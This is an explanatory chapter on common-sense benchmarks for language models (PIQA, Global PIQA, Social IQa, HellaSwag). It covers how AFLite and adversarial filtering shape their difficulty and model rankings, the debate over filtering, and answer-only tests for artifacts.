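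After filtering, RoBERTa scored 79.1% and people 94.0%. RoBERTa's training set of about 41,000 questions included ones AFLite had deleted from the test. When Sakaguchi and colleagues trained it only on the 9,248 training questions that remained after filtering, it did no better than guessing. The smaller training set may explain part of this, but the result also fits AFLite's aim of leaving questions where training on some helps little with the others.

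Le Bras and colleagues ran a cleaner check on artificial data, where they knew which clues were false. They generated points in concentric circles, which a linear classifier can't separate, and gave 75% of the points an extra feature that revealed their class. With the widest gap between circles, a linear classifier scored 83.5% before AFLite filtering and 50.7% after it. A more flexible classifier that could learn the circles dropped only from 97.0% to 90.7%. The filtering had removed most of the false clue and left the real task largely intact.

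The results were less clear on real data. SNLI is a large dataset of sentence pairs in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. After AFLite filtered SNLI, RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 92.6% to 62.6%. Training on a random sample of the same size lowered its accuracy by only about four points, so the smaller dataset explains little of the drop. But human accuracy also fell, from 88.1% to 77.8%. One deleted pair states that a man in a green apron smiles behind a food stand, and then that a man smiles. That pair is predictable because it is easy. AFLite selects items based only on whether a classifier can predict the correct label, so it can delete valid easy items along with the flawed ones.

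### Deleting items instead of rewriting them

The adversarial filtering (AF) used to build HellaSwag swaps new machine-written endings into an item until the item is hard. AFLite only keeps or deletes whole items, and it does not have to retrain a large model in every round. Sakaguchi and colleagues also wanted to avoid AF's reliance on machine-written text, which a model may learn to recognise.

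For PIQA, Bisk and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-Large on 5,000 items and used it to compute embeddings for the rest. AFLite changed which goals remained, but people wrote all the surviving tricks. If AFLite affected PIQA as it did SNLI, it removed some ordinary facts about objects along with the artifacts, so the test leans towards less obvious facts. AFLite could detect only patterns that a linear classifier could find in BERT's embeddings, so other clues may remain. Showing a model the two solutions without the goal is a more direct way to look for them.

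### The first results

Bisk and colleagues fine-tuned three models on the practice items. The table shows their scores on both PIQA and HellaSwag, with the correction for guessing.

| | PIQA (%) | PIQA, corrected (%) | HellaSwag (%) | HellaSwag, corrected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 69.2 | 38.4 | 41.7 | 22.3 |
| BERT-Large | 66.8 | 33.6 | 47.3 | 29.7 |
| RoBERTa | 77.1 | 54.2 | 85.2 | 80.3 |
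| People | 94.9 | 89.8 | 95.6 | 94.1 |

The two tests ranked GPT and BERT differently from the start, with GPT beating BERT on PIQA and losing to it on HellaSwag. GPT's lead on PIQA is only about twice its standard error on some 3,000 test items, and BERT's fine-tuning was unstable, with some settings giving scores near chance. Bisk and colleagues were not surprised that BERT came last, because they had used it to filter the items.

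Longer training on more text gained RoBERTa about 51 corrected points over BERT on HellaSwag but only 21 on PIQA. RoBERTa closed most of the gap to human accuracy on HellaSwag within months, but it was still 18 raw points behind people on PIQA. Some of the contrast may come from the wrong answers. A 2018 language model generated HellaSwag's, and a better model can spot its mistakes, but that doesn't help with PIQA's, which people wrote to be subtly wrong.

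The human score is the majority vote of workers who had scored at least 90% on a qualifying task, so it is not what a typical person would score alone. Some of their apparent mistakes involved answers that were correct but took a web search to confirm. Bisk and colleagues therefore thought it reasonable to expect that models trained on large amounts of web text might one day pass the human score. By November 2026, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base had passed it, scoring 96.0% when given five solved examples, according to LLM Reference, a website that tracks benchmark scores.

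### Which words RoBERTa got wrong

The small differences between solutions help show which concepts caused errors. If two solutions differ only in the word "water", the item tests knowledge of water. RoBERTa scored 79.2% on the validation items overall. It scored 90% where the solutions differed in "spoon", but only 75% for "water" and 66% for "freeze". For "before", "after", "top" and "bottom", its accuracy was close to chance. These percentages are rough because each word separates the solutions in only a small share of the roughly 2,000 validation items.

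About 300 training items depended on the word "water", so a shortage of examples does not explain the trouble with it. Bisk and colleagues suggest that "water" is harder than "spoon" because water has so many uses. A worker can replace it with milk or alcohol, and whether this ruins the result depends on the task. A spoon has fewer uses, and its common replacements, such as a fork, a knife or a toothpick, are sharp or have prongs.

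In one item RoBERTa got wrong, the goal is to remove strawberry stems by pushing a straw through the fruit. The solutions differ only in whether the straw enters from the top or the bottom. "Top" and "bottom" are both common in instructions, and choosing between them requires some idea of where the stem is and which way it will come out.

RoBERTa did somewhat worse when the two solutions differed more. For the goal of adding feet to a coaster, it wrongly chose fixing a board underneath with zip ties and a glue gun over gluing on four slices of a glue stick. Such a pair tests more than one fact, because the model has to work out the results of two different procedures, one of which uses a familiar object in an unfamiliar way.

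### Common sense in other languages

PIQA's items are in English and start from projects on one website. *Global PIQA* (2025) extends the format to many other languages and places. More than 350 contributors, most of them language-technology researchers, wrote and checked items in languages they speak, and were offered co-authorship in return. The October 2025 version covered 116 language varieties, and the current one covers 141.

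For the main part of the test, each group submitted at least 100 items rather than translating PIQA. Each item had a prompt and two similar solutions, and the organisers encouraged groups to use local food, objects and customs. The organisers removed items that were off the subject or looked trivial, along with most pairs whose solutions differed greatly in length. They did not run AFLite. They then chose 100 items per variety, taking culturally specific ones first. They also widened the subject to include social norms and general local knowledge, so the test no longer measures only physical common sense, despite its name.

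Later checks by native speakers led to changes in 7.3% of the items. Two groups' datasets had many reversed answer keys, and the reviewers replaced 22 Malayalam items that made no sense. In small checks of the submitted items in 12 language varieties, human accuracy averaged about 95%. The team then revised items where people's answers disagreed with the key.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest average in the 2025 results, at 91.7%. It scored 95.6% on Western European languages but 80.2% on sub-Saharan African ones. Even within a single test format, the ranking of two models can change with the language and the local knowledge tested. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B beat Gemma 3 27B in Western Europe (88.7% to 86.1%) and East Asia (88.2% to 82.2%), but lost in sub-Saharan Africa (61.5% to 67.2%) and South Asia (77.7% to 82.6%).

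A model could score low in a language because it reads the language poorly or because it lacks local knowledge. To separate these causes, the current version of *Global PIQA* adds about 100 questions without cultural references. Two English speakers wrote the questions, each with four options, and native speakers corrected machine translations into 131 language varieties. The table gives the best model's accuracy on both parts for five languages, with accuracy corrected for guessing in brackets.

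| Language | Translated questions (%) | Locally written items (%) |
|---|---|---|
| English | 100 (100) | 96 (92) |
| Malagasy (Madagascar) | 95 (93) | 76 (52) |
| Lingala (Central Africa) | 92 (89) | 72 (44) |
| Isoko (Nigeria) | 60 (47) | 96 (92) |
| Ekpeye (Nigeria) | 32 (9) | 70 (40) |

The model evidently handles Malagasy and Lingala well enough to answer general questions, but it does much worse on the local ones. With 100 items per language, the gaps are too large to be sampling error. Missing cultural knowledge is a natural explanation, but flawed local items could produce the same pattern.

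Isoko and Ekpeye show the reverse. The best model hardly beats guessing on the translated Ekpeye questions, yet it scores 70% on the items that Ekpeye speakers wrote. The model is unlikely to know more about local life than about ordinary objects. The local items may be easier, or they may contain clues that let a model choose correctly without understanding much of the text. Many of the items marked as culturally specific mention a local dish or custom but don't require knowledge of it. Differences between languages in scores on the local items can therefore reflect how people wrote the items as well as what the model knows.

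## Social IQa: wrong answers taken from a different question

Unlike HellaSwag and PIQA items, an SIQA item has an explicit question between the situation and the answers. To get wrong answers that don't sound wrong, Sap and colleagues showed workers the same situation with a different question and used their replies as distractors. The workers were trying to answer correctly, but a good reply to "What did Alex need to do before this?" is usually a bad reply to "What will Alex want to do next?"

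### ATOMIC and its nine kinds of inference

SIQA's situations and questions start from ATOMIC, a collection of if-then statements about everyday events. To build *ATOMIC*, Sap, Le Bras and colleagues (2018) gathered about 24,000 short event phrases from stories, books, Google's counts of common phrases and Wiktionary's idioms. They replaced people with "PersonX" and "PersonY" and unusual details with a blank, which gave phrases like "PersonX spills ___ all over the floor".

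They could have searched texts for the causes and effects of these events, but they expected reporting bias to leave gaps, so they asked crowd workers. For each event and each kind of inference, up to three workers wrote as many as four likely answers. This produced 877,000 statements of nine kinds. The examples below are for "PersonX pays PersonY a compliment", except for two about making Y's coffee. The last column shows how many of SIQA's 1,954 development items belong to each kind, as counted by Sap, Le Bras and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Theory-of-Mind?*

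| Kind of inference | Example | SIQA items |
|---|---|---|
| Why X did it | X wanted to be nice | 238 |
| What X needed to do first | X put coffee in the filter (coffee) | 228 |
| How one would describe X | X is caring | 287 |
| How X feels afterwards | X feels good | 223 |
| What X wants to do next | X wants to chat with Y | 338 |
| What happens to X | Y thanks X (coffee) | 99 |
| How others feel afterwards | Y feels flattered | 192 |
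| What others want to do next | Y wants to return the compliment | 230 |
| What happens to others | Y smiles | 119 |

Questions about what somebody will want to do next make up 29% of Social IQa's items, and questions about feelings make up 21%. Descriptions account for 15%, motives and needs for 12% each, and effects for 11%. About a quarter of the items ask about something before the event, and 28% ask about somebody other than the main person.

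ATOMIC stores several likely answers to each question, and workers who checked a sample of one another's answers accepted 86% of them. A multiple-choice test has to mark one answer correct and two wrong, which is one reason some of SIQA's answer keys are disputed.

### What happened after Alex spilled the food

Workers first turned each ATOMIC phrase into an ordinary sentence, such as "Alex spilled food all over the floor." In the next task, workers saw that sentence with an automatically generated question, "What will Alex want to do next?" They added detail to the situation (the food made a huge mess), reworded the question if it was too vague, and wrote two right answers, one of which was "mop up".

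The same workers also wrote two wrong answers, which were supposed to match the right ones in topic, length and style. "Taste the food" and "run around in the mess" are probably examples. The other two wrong answers came from asking workers a different question about the same spill, "What did Alex need to do before this?" They replied "have slippery hands" and "get ready to eat". Slippery hands explain the spill well, but they aren't something Alex would want next.

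Each situation therefore had four candidate distractors, two handwritten and two switched, and the finished item used two of them. In the SIQA paper's example, the two distractors are Alex tasting the food and Alex running around in the mess. Both look handwritten, so an SIQA item doesn't always contain a switched answer.

### Do switched answers sound like right ones?

People inventing wrong answers may make them unpleasant or absurd. In one item, Tracy has just given birth, and one option for what will happen to her is that she will throw her baby at the wall. A model can avoid answers like this just by preferring pleasant ones.

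Sap and colleagues measured this tendency with a dictionary of words that people had rated for valence (how pleasant a word is), arousal (how intense) and dominance (how much it suggests control). They compared the average ratings of right and wrong answers using Cohen's *d*:

*d* = (mean of one group − mean of the other) / standard deviation

A *d* of 0 means the averages are equal, and researchers usually call values below 0.2 small. Switched answers differed from right answers by 0.1 or less. Handwritten wrong answers differed much more in valence and dominance. All three types of answer had similar arousal.

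The result supports the method, but it covers only the average tone of the words. Grammar can still reveal that an option is wrong. In one item, Kai has used Will's computer to order something from Amazon, and the question is what Kai will want to do next. One option, "wanted to save money on shipping", looks like a reply to a question about why Kai did it. Its past tense doesn't fit the question, so a model could reject it without knowing anything about shopping or people.

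*Academically intelligent LLMs are not necessarily socially intelligent* (2024) reuses question switching in a test based on online posts and also reports differences below 0.1. That comparison is less informative because GPT-3.5 wrote the right answers and some of the wrong ones, and answers from the same source tend to sound alike.

### Choosing and checking the options

To assemble an item, Sap and colleagues picked one of the right answers at random and added the two wrong answers that followed from it least. For example, if the right answer was "mop up" and a worker had offered "clean the floor" as a wrong answer, this rule would probably have excluded it, since anyone who mops up is cleaning the floor.

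They took the idea from *From Recognition to Cognition* (2018), which presents a test about film stills. That test uses the right answers to some questions as wrong answers to others. It scores each possible pairing of question *i* with answer *j* as

*W* = log *P*(answer *j* is relevant to question *i*) + λ log(1 − *P*(answer *j* means the same as the right answer))

The first term favours tempting answers, and the second penalises answers that might be correct. A higher λ reduces the risk that a "wrong" answer is actually correct, but it makes the test easier. SIQA needed only the second term because all four candidates were already about the same situation.

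The film test also uses every right answer exactly three times as a wrong one, so each answer is correct in a quarter of its appearances. BERT scored only 27.7% when it saw only the answers, where guessing would score 25%. SIQA's switched answers are similar in style to right answers but lack this exact balance, and BERT-Large did clearly better than guessing when it saw only SIQA's options.

An answer with low entailment can still be right. "Order a takeaway" doesn't follow from "mop up", but Alex might well want to do both, so people had to check the items. Three workers answered each one, and five more answered each development and test item in a second round. Sap and colleagues used the majority's choice as the key and dropped items without a majority. Agreement among the three workers, corrected for chance, was 0.70 on a scale where 1 is perfect. This is high for such a task, but a sizeable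 minority could still have disagreed on some items.

In the last step, the team applied a light form of adversarial filtering, citing the AFLite paper by Sakaguchi and colleagues. They used a classifier of writing style and filtered only the development and test sets, because filtering the training set had not significantly changed the results. A model fine-tuned on SIQA can therefore learn clues from the training items that are less useful on the test set.

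### Very short answers

SIQA's answers average 3.6 tokens, far fewer than HellaSwag's endings or PIQA's solutions. Right answers (3.65 tokens) and wrong ones (3.58) are almost the same length. The situation averages 14 tokens and the question six, so most of an item's text is the same for every answer.

Such short answers leave little room for the clumsy writing that can expose HellaSwag's wrong endings, and most make sense on their own. In one item, Jesse is pet sitting for Addison and has come over to walk the dog. The question is what Jesse needed to do before this, and the options are to feed the dog, get a key from Addison and walk the dog. A pet sitter might do all three, but only getting the key had to come first. Short answers also give a model little text on which to base a probability, which may contribute to SIQA's low zero-shot scores.

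### The first results and what came after

After fine-tuning, BERT-Large scored 64.5% on the test set, BERT-Base 63.1% and GPT 63.0%. People scored 84.4% on test items and 86.9% on a sample of the development items. BERT-Large's lead over the other two models is only slightly larger than the standard error of about one point. The same three models were nearly seven points apart on HellaSwag, and GPT beat BERT-Large on PIQA, so the three tests together didn't consistently show which model had more common sense.

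BERT-Large beat guessing after a few hundred training items, but its progress slowed at around 20,000. Sap and colleagues extended the curve and estimated that it would need nearly a million items to pass 80%. As with HellaSwag, a better model made the estimate obsolete. By August 2020 a system based on RoBERTa had reached 83.2% on the Allen Institute's leaderboard, according to Kejriwal and Shen (2020), in *Do Fine-tuned Commonsense Language Models Really Generalize?*

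Of the 24 open models that Ettinger and colleagues compared in 2025, 22 scored between 76% and 87% on SIQA when the prompt presented the options as a multiple-choice question. The best, Qwen 2.5 32B, scored 86.6%, about as high as people. SIQA in this format therefore leaves little room to distinguish between good models.

### The wrong time and the wrong person

BERT-Large often chose an answer that suited the situation but not the question. In one item, Remy gives her account to Skylar, a hotel concierge, so that she can check in. Asked what Remy will want to do next, BERT chose "arrive at a hotel", which she must already have done, instead of getting the key. In another, Aubrey loses to Alex at arm wrestling despite being older and stronger. Asked how Alex feels, BERT chose "ashamed", which suits Aubrey, instead of "boastful". Sap and colleagues suspected that BERT was relying on which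 words often go together, not on who did what and when.

GPT-3, a much larger model from 2020, made similar mistakes. In the 2022 study, Sap and colleagues gave it up to 35 solved examples of the same kind as each question, and its accuracy reached 55%. In one item, Aubrey earns extra money by babysitting Tracy's children. GPT-3 predicted that Tracy would want to save up for a vacation, but Aubrey is the one earning the money. Tracy would more likely want to show her appreciation. GPT-3 scored 5 to 15 points higher on questions about the main person than on questions about others, possibly because writers tend to follow a main character and say less about what everybody else feels or wants.

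In a March 2023 update, GPT-4 scored 79.3% on 400 items but was still 7 points weaker on questions about others. The sample had only about a hundred such questions, so that gap could be due to chance, but all the models in the update showed the same weakness. GPT-4's overall score is harder to interpret because its training data included parts of a benchmark collection that contains SIQA's development items.

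The models were less alike in which kinds of question were hard for them. BERT-Large did relatively well on questions about what people needed to do beforehand, while GPT-3 did worst on those. Both did fairly well on questions about motives. (The SIQA paper describes questions about effects as difficult for BERT in the text but easy in a caption.) BERT was fine-tuned and GPT-3 was not, which may explain part of the difference. Still, changing the mix of question types could change how far apart two models score on SIQA.

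### Matching an answer to the question

In HellaSwag, the task is always to find what comes next, so a model never has to work out the question. In SIQA, a wrong answer to one question can be the right answer to another about the same situation. "Have slippery hands" is wrong only because the question is about what Alex will want to do next. A model that judges only how well each answer fits the situation, as it could in a continuation test, cannot rule it out.

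Results on COPA, a test in which a model picks the cause or effect of an event, suggest that training on SIQA helps in ways that training on continuation items doesn't. BERT-Large's best score on COPA was 80.8%. Training it on SIQA first raised this to 83.4%, while training it first on SWAG, HellaSwag's predecessor, lowered it to 76.2%. Sap and colleagues credit SIQA's social and emotional content. Another possible explanation is that SIQA includes questions about causes, while SWAG only covers what happens next.

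To test transfer between the three benchmarks, Kejriwal and Shen fine-tuned a RoBERTa system on the training items of one and evaluated it on the development items of another.

| Trained on | HellaSwag (%) | PIQA (%) | SIQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 83.5 | 69.9 | 51.5 |
| PIQA | 56.4 | 75.6 | 51.0 |
| SIQA | 60.4 | 68.7 | 76.9 |

RoBERTa depended more on training with a benchmark's own items for SIQA than for HellaSwag or PIQA. When it was trained on either of the other two benchmarks instead, its margin over guessing on SIQA was only about 40% of what it was after training on SIQA. Under the same comparison, it kept 54% to 61% of its margin on HellaSwag and 73% to 78% on PIQA.

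This would make sense if RoBERTa had to learn to use the question, but two other results from the same experiment complicate that explanation. Training on CycIC, a general common-sense test with explicit questions, gave only 49.3% on SIQA, though CycIC has just 6,570 training items. Training on aNLI, in which a model chooses the more likely explanation for two observations and sees no question, gave 53.1%. Practice with questions in general was evidently not enough, and RoBERTa may also have needed to learn SIQA's subject matter or the habits of the people who wrote its answers.

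## How the model used for filtering affects difficulty and rankings

In the first results, BERT-Large beat the original GPT on HellaSwag and SIQA but lost to it on PIQA, where BERT had been used to delete predictable items.

| Test | BERT-Large (%) | GPT (%) | BERT's lead (points) | Filter | Source of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 47.3 | 41.7 | 5.6 | BERT-Large | GPT |
| SIQA | 64.5 | 63.0 | 1.5 | A classifier of writing style | People |
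| PIQA | 66.8 | 69.2 | −2.4 | BERT-Large | People |

Bisk and colleagues attribute BERT's last place on PIQA to the filter, noting that BERT generally beat GPT on other benchmarks of the time. But BERT-Large was also HellaSwag's discriminator, and it still ranked first on that benchmark.

### How much the filter explains

The order of the steps may explain the difference. People checked HellaSwag's endings after adversarial filtering (AF), and their checks undid part of the filtering's effect on BERT. On PIQA, AFLite ran last, after people had checked the items, so no later step reduced its effect.

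GPT may have had its own disadvantage on HellaSwag, because it generated the wrong endings and might rate them as likely. A comparison with BERT-Base, which is about GPT's size, gives little evidence of this. The two were level on SIQA, and GPT scored slightly higher on HellaSwag. The comparison is imperfect because BERT-Base is closely related to the model used for filtering, which may have lowered its HellaSwag score too.

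A check with newer models also found little effect. *From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (2026) describes a test in which language models write the problems. It compares each model family's average accuracy on problems written by one of its own members with the average of all other models on the same problems. The family's average was 0.5 points lower for GPT, 0.2 points lower for Gemini and 2.0 points higher for Claude. These figures don't adjust for each family's overall ability, so they could hide a small disadvantage on a family's own problems.

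The filter probably did cost BERT something on PIQA, though chance and BERT's unstable fine-tuning may also have contributed to GPT's small lead.

### A weaker filter makes an easier test

To estimate how hard HellaSwag would be for future models, Zellers and colleagues tested BERT-Large on versions of the WikiHow part built with weaker filters. The filters ranged from SWAG's simple style classifiers to BERT-Large itself, and the team skipped the human check.

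The weakest filters barely lowered BERT-Large's score. BERT-Large scored 63% when BERT-Base was the filter and about 41% on WikiHow endings it filtered itself. GPT wrote the endings in both cases, so changing the filter changed the score by about 22 points.

The team was somewhat reassured by the 63%, since a model with three times as many parameters as the filter still fell well short of solving the task. But RoBERTa soon did far better on the finished items, although it is hardly larger than BERT-Large (355 million parameters to 340 million). Testing a larger model had not shown how much longer training would improve scores.

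Le Bras and colleagues ran a similar comparison with AFLite on SNLI, the dataset of sentence pairs. They filtered the dataset separately with embeddings from three models, of which ESIM is the oldest and weakest, then trained and tested models on the remaining examples.

| Model tested | No filter (%) | ESIM as filter (%) | BERT as filter (%) | RoBERTa as filter (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESIM | 88.7 | 61.5 | 54.2 | 51.9 |
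| BERT | 91.3 | 74.7 | 61.8 | 57.0 |
| RoBERTa | 92.6 | 78.9 | 71.4 | 62.6 |
| People | 88.1 | 82.3 | 80.3 | 77.8 |

Stronger filters lowered every score. The three models stayed in the same order, but the gaps between them changed. RoBERTa led BERT by 1.3 points without a filter, 4.2 with ESIM as the filter, 9.6 with BERT and 5.6 with RoBERTa. Each model did relatively worse on the items that its own embeddings had selected. An effect of this size could easily determine which of two nearly equal models ranks higher.

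### Why a filter hurts its own model

Suppose models A and B each answer 80 of 100 items correctly. Both get the same 70 items right, each gets another 10 right that the other misses, and both miss the last 10. If the test's makers delete every item A answers correctly, 20 items remain. A scores 0% on them and B scores 50%. Filtering with B instead reverses the scores, even though the models scored the same on the original 100 items.

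AFLite has a milder effect because it deletes only examples whose answers simple classifiers can predict from a partly trained model's embeddings. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) measured this effect using 18 models, both for filtering and for evaluation. They included BERT, RoBERTa and several versions of DeBERTa, which was then among the strongest models available. The largest had about 1.5 billion parameters. The datasets were SIQA, SNLI, MNLI (which resembles SNLI but draws on more kinds of text) and Cosmos QA, a multiple-choice test about everyday stories.

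The researchers changed AFLite to filter only the evaluation items. They first trained each filter model on a small part of the training data (5,000 items for SIQA), then trained the linear classifiers only on training items. AFLite removed an evaluation item if at least 75% of the classifiers predicted its correct answer, with no limit on how many items it could remove in one round. The researchers fine-tuned separate copies of all 18 models on the full training set and tested them on the remaining evaluation items.

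The first round of filtering usually removed more than half of the evaluation items. Stronger filters generally led to lower scores. On MNLI, where guessing gives 33%, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest DeBERTa. On SIQA, models scored between 42.4% and 81.2% before filtering, and most stayed well above guessing even with the strongest filter. Phang and colleagues suggest that the classifiers were worse at finding easy items in SIQA because the models were still far from solving it.

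The weakest models were a partial exception, since their scores rose slightly as the filters got stronger, possibly because weak models rely on simple rules of thumb. A weak filter keeps the items that break these rules, so other weak models also fail on them. A strong filter can answer many of those items, so it deletes them.

### What happened to the rankings

Nearly every model fell several places in the ranking of 18 when filtering used its own embeddings, and none rose. The exceptions were the weakest models, which were already too low in the ranking to fall that far. This supports Bisk and colleagues' explanation for BERT's last place on PIQA.

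The rankings were still unstable without those cases. Strong filters greatly distorted the order on MNLI and SNLI. On SIQA and Cosmos QA, better models still tended to rank higher, but the exact order depended on the filter.

Some of this instability is noise. With strong filters, the MNLI and SNLI scores fell within a range of about ten points, where a few items can move a model several places. Filtering also leaves fewer items, which makes scores less precise. If 500 of SIQA's 1,954 development items remained, the standard error of a score near 50% would double from about 1.1 points to 2.2. Changes in rank therefore don't prove that each filter favoured particular models. It is better evidence that the models used for filtering consistently fell, because noise would have moved some of them up.

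People also disagreed more about the surviving items. Five people had labelled each MNLI item, and on average 88.5% of them agreed with the answer key. With the strongest filter, agreement was 90.6% on the items deleted in the first round and 73.2% on those that survived. The surviving items may be hard, ambiguous or mislabelled, and a ranking based on them partly reflects how models handle questions on which people disagree. Phang and colleagues ran this check only on MNLI and SNLI.

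Phang and colleagues looked for datasets that nobody had already filtered with a model, but Sap and colleagues had lightly filtered SIQA's development and test items. The SIQA results therefore come from filtering these items a second time, after the first filtering had removed some of the easiest.

Almost all the models in the study were of BERT's type, which reads a whole text at once, and all were fine-tuned for the task. Current models usually write from left to right, and developers test them without fine-tuning. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) ranked 14 such models on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, before and after filtering it with AFLite. The rankings on the filtered test had correlations of 0.94 to 0.98 with those on the full test, about the same as for random selections of the same size.

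The rankings changed much less in this study, but its conditions also made changes less likely. The filter was a separate embedding model that was not one of the models evaluated. Filtering kept between half and three-quarters of the items, and the evaluated models ranged from the small DistilGPT2 to a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, so their order was hard to change. The two studies are compatible if filtering mainly changes the order of similar models, especially when one of them is the filter.

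*JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese, looks more directly at how filtering affects models from the filter's own family. Models from five families filtered its questions, and the paper compares 15 models from those families with three from other families. The Claude and GPT families scored high even though they had helped with the filtering, which the paper attributes to their strong safety training. A good model can evidently stay near the top of a test that models from its own family filtered, as BERT did on HellaSwag. The comparison can't show whether such a model would have scored even higher with a different filter.

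### The dispute over filtering

Zellers and colleagues planned to keep rebuilding HellaSwag. They would consider the task solved only when nobody could use the latest models to build another version that those models fail, because a high score on one version could just mean that models had learned its artifacts.

Le Bras and colleagues defend filtering as a way to remove artifacts that nobody has thought to look for. A RoBERTa model that saw only the second sentence of each SNLI pair scored 72.0% before filtering and 48.5% after it, so AFLite removed many items that a model could answer without comparing the sentences. Training on filtered data also helped on a test where shallow matching leads to wrong answers. In one type of item, the second sentence repeats consecutive words from the first but doesn't follow from it, as in "the judge near the lawyer smiled" and "the lawyer smiled". RoBERTa's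 accuracy on these items rose from 28.2% to 46.3% after training on a filtered third of SNLI instead of the whole dataset. It also improved on most of the other outside tests but got slightly worse on a few.

These gains show that the deleted training items had encouraged bad habits, but they are weaker evidence that the remaining items make a good test. A teacher might spend less time on simple addition once a class has learned it, but an arithmetic exam without addition would be incomplete.

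In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) accept that artifacts and near-perfect scores are real problems, but argue that filtering can remove items that test necessary skills merely because the filter model already has those skills. If BERT had been good at questions about kitchen tools, for instance, AFLite could have removed many of them from PIQA. A later model that was bad at such questions would then lose few points for it.

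Bowman and Dahl also object that a filtered test rewards models for differing from the filter. In the example with models A and B, B gained 50 points on A just by making different mistakes. They suggest that a developer could exploit this by training a new model on different text from the filter's. The new model would be less likely to share the filter's mistakes and could top the leaderboard without understanding more.

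Filtering with several models reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. *HeurekaBench* (2026), a test of AI research assistants, discarded multiple-choice questions that both GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet answered correctly. Under that rule, 30 of the 100 items in the earlier example would remain, and A and B would each score 33%. A third model that also answered 80 of the 100 correctly would score higher than both unless all 20 of its mistakes were among those 30.

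Bowman and Dahl prefer carefully checked, unfiltered tests that cover the whole task, but these have to be larger. They estimate that detecting an improvement from 98% to 98.1% takes about a hundred times as many items as detecting one from 80% to 81%. Filtering is attractive because it removes the items that every model answers correctly, which don't help distinguish good models.

Much of the dispute arises because AFLite cannot distinguish items that an artifact gives away from items that are merely easy. On TruthfulQA, it also left many known artifacts in place. Namjoo and colleagues tried to identify the correct answers using six surface features, such as length and the number of negations. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.72 on the full test, 0.60 after filtering with AFLite and 0.53 after using a method that targeted those features. A filter that targets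 known artifacts is less likely to delete an item just because it is easy, but it will miss artifacts that nobody has identified.

### When models outgrow the filter

A filtering model makes a test hard for models with roughly the same weaknesses. Chizhov and colleagues observe that the original GPT is now far behind current models, and that what fooled BERT-type models may not be relevant to newer ones. By 2023, GPT-4 had almost matched people on HellaSwag. The mistakes such a model still makes may have little to do with the difficulty AF added, and unclear or faulty items probably account for more of them.

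In *PerCoR*, Alikhani, Bagherifard and colleagues (2025) tested how much HellaSwag's original wrong endings help newer models by replacing them. They kept the contexts and correct endings, and replaced each wrong ending with the correct ending of another item, so people had written every option. An embedding model scored each candidate by its similarity to the context and to the true ending. They tried 30 ways of weighting these similarities and kept the one that was hardest for GPT-4o-mini. They made an easier and a harder version.

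| Version of HellaSwag | People (%) | Drop for GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 3 27B (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 90 | |
| Easier replacement | 89.5 | 5–7 |
| Harder replacement | 83 | 14–16 |

Alikhani and colleagues conclude that the models had been exploiting flaws in the machine-written endings. The easier version is better evidence for this, because people did about as well on it as on the original while both models did worse. On the harder version people also lost seven points, so some of the new endings may be closer to correct. The human scores come from only 200 items per version, too few to rule out a small drop on the easier one. Gemma lost about as much as GPT-4o-mini, although only GPT-4o-mini had served as the filter. The method adjusted only two numbers to make the test harder, which left little room to target one model's particular mistakes.

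Human-written endings also avoid a problem with the plan to keep rebuilding HellaSwag. AF depends on a generator that still makes mistakes, as Zellers and colleagues recognised. A current model would usually write a sensible continuation, which the human checkers would have to reject.

PIQA has no machine-written endings that could become easier as models improve, but the items that AFLite deleted are still missing. A current model's PIQA score therefore still depends on a selection made with BERT, even if the remaining items are now easy for that model.

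## Answering without seeing the question

Filtering removes only the clues that the filtering model can detect. Testers can check for remaining clues with an answer-only test, which hides the context and question. If a model still does much better than guessing, the options alone contain useful clues, which may come from a flaw in the item or from ordinary common sense.

Li, Kuncoro and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Investigation of Commonsense Knowledge in Large Language Models*, illustrate the usual zero-shot version with an SIQA item. Tracy takes Jesse's students on a field trip and pays for everyone, and the question is how one would describe Tracy. With the full item, the model reads the situation and the words "Tracy is", then gives each answer a probability. In the answer-only version, it gives "very generous" a probability with no text in front of it. The score *s* of an answer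 is its average log-probability per token:

with the question: *s* = (1/*n*) Σ log *P*(*y*ᵢ | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ᵢ₋₁)

answer only: *s* = (1/*n*) Σ log *P*(*y*ᵢ | *y*₁ … *y*ᵢ₋₁)

Here *x* is the context and question, and *y*₁ to *y*ₙ are the tokens of the answer. The option with the highest score counts as the model's choice. Testers can also list all the options in one prompt and ask for the best one, which lets the model compare them.

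Guessing rates differ between the tests, so the useful figure is how much of a model's margin over guessing survives. If *p* is its accuracy on full items, *a* its answer-only accuracy and *g* the guessing rate, then

share kept = (*a* − *g*) / (*p* − *g*)

One test removes the context or question and measures the share of its margin over guessing that a model keeps. A share near 0 means the model needs the missing text to beat guessing, and a share near 1 means it scores about as well without it. On SWAG, BERT-Large kept about four-fifths of its margin.

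### HellaSwag without the beginning of the scene

Chizhov and colleagues tested ten models, eight with 1 to 2 billion parameters and two with 32 billion, on HellaSwag's validation items. Each model answered with the full context, with no context, and with the context replaced by "Lorem ipsum", a meaningless filler text. All ten scored well above chance in every version. On average, about 68% of their predictions stayed the same when the context was missing.

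The table breaks this figure down for three of the models, as percentages of all items.

| Model | Same right ending | Same wrong ending | Right only with context | Right only without context | Two different wrong endings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 32 | 39 | 14 | 5 | 10 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 43 | 26 | 19 | 4 | 7 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 60 | 12 | 24 | 2 | 3 |

The endings alone are often enough for Qwen to choose the right one. It chose the same right ending with and without the context on 60% of the items. Chizhov and colleagues conclude that the context plays no decisive role in about 68% of cases, but that is a little too strong. Qwen may still have used the context when it was given, even on items where it chose the same ending without it. The context also changed Qwen's choice from wrong to right twelve times as often as from right to wrong.

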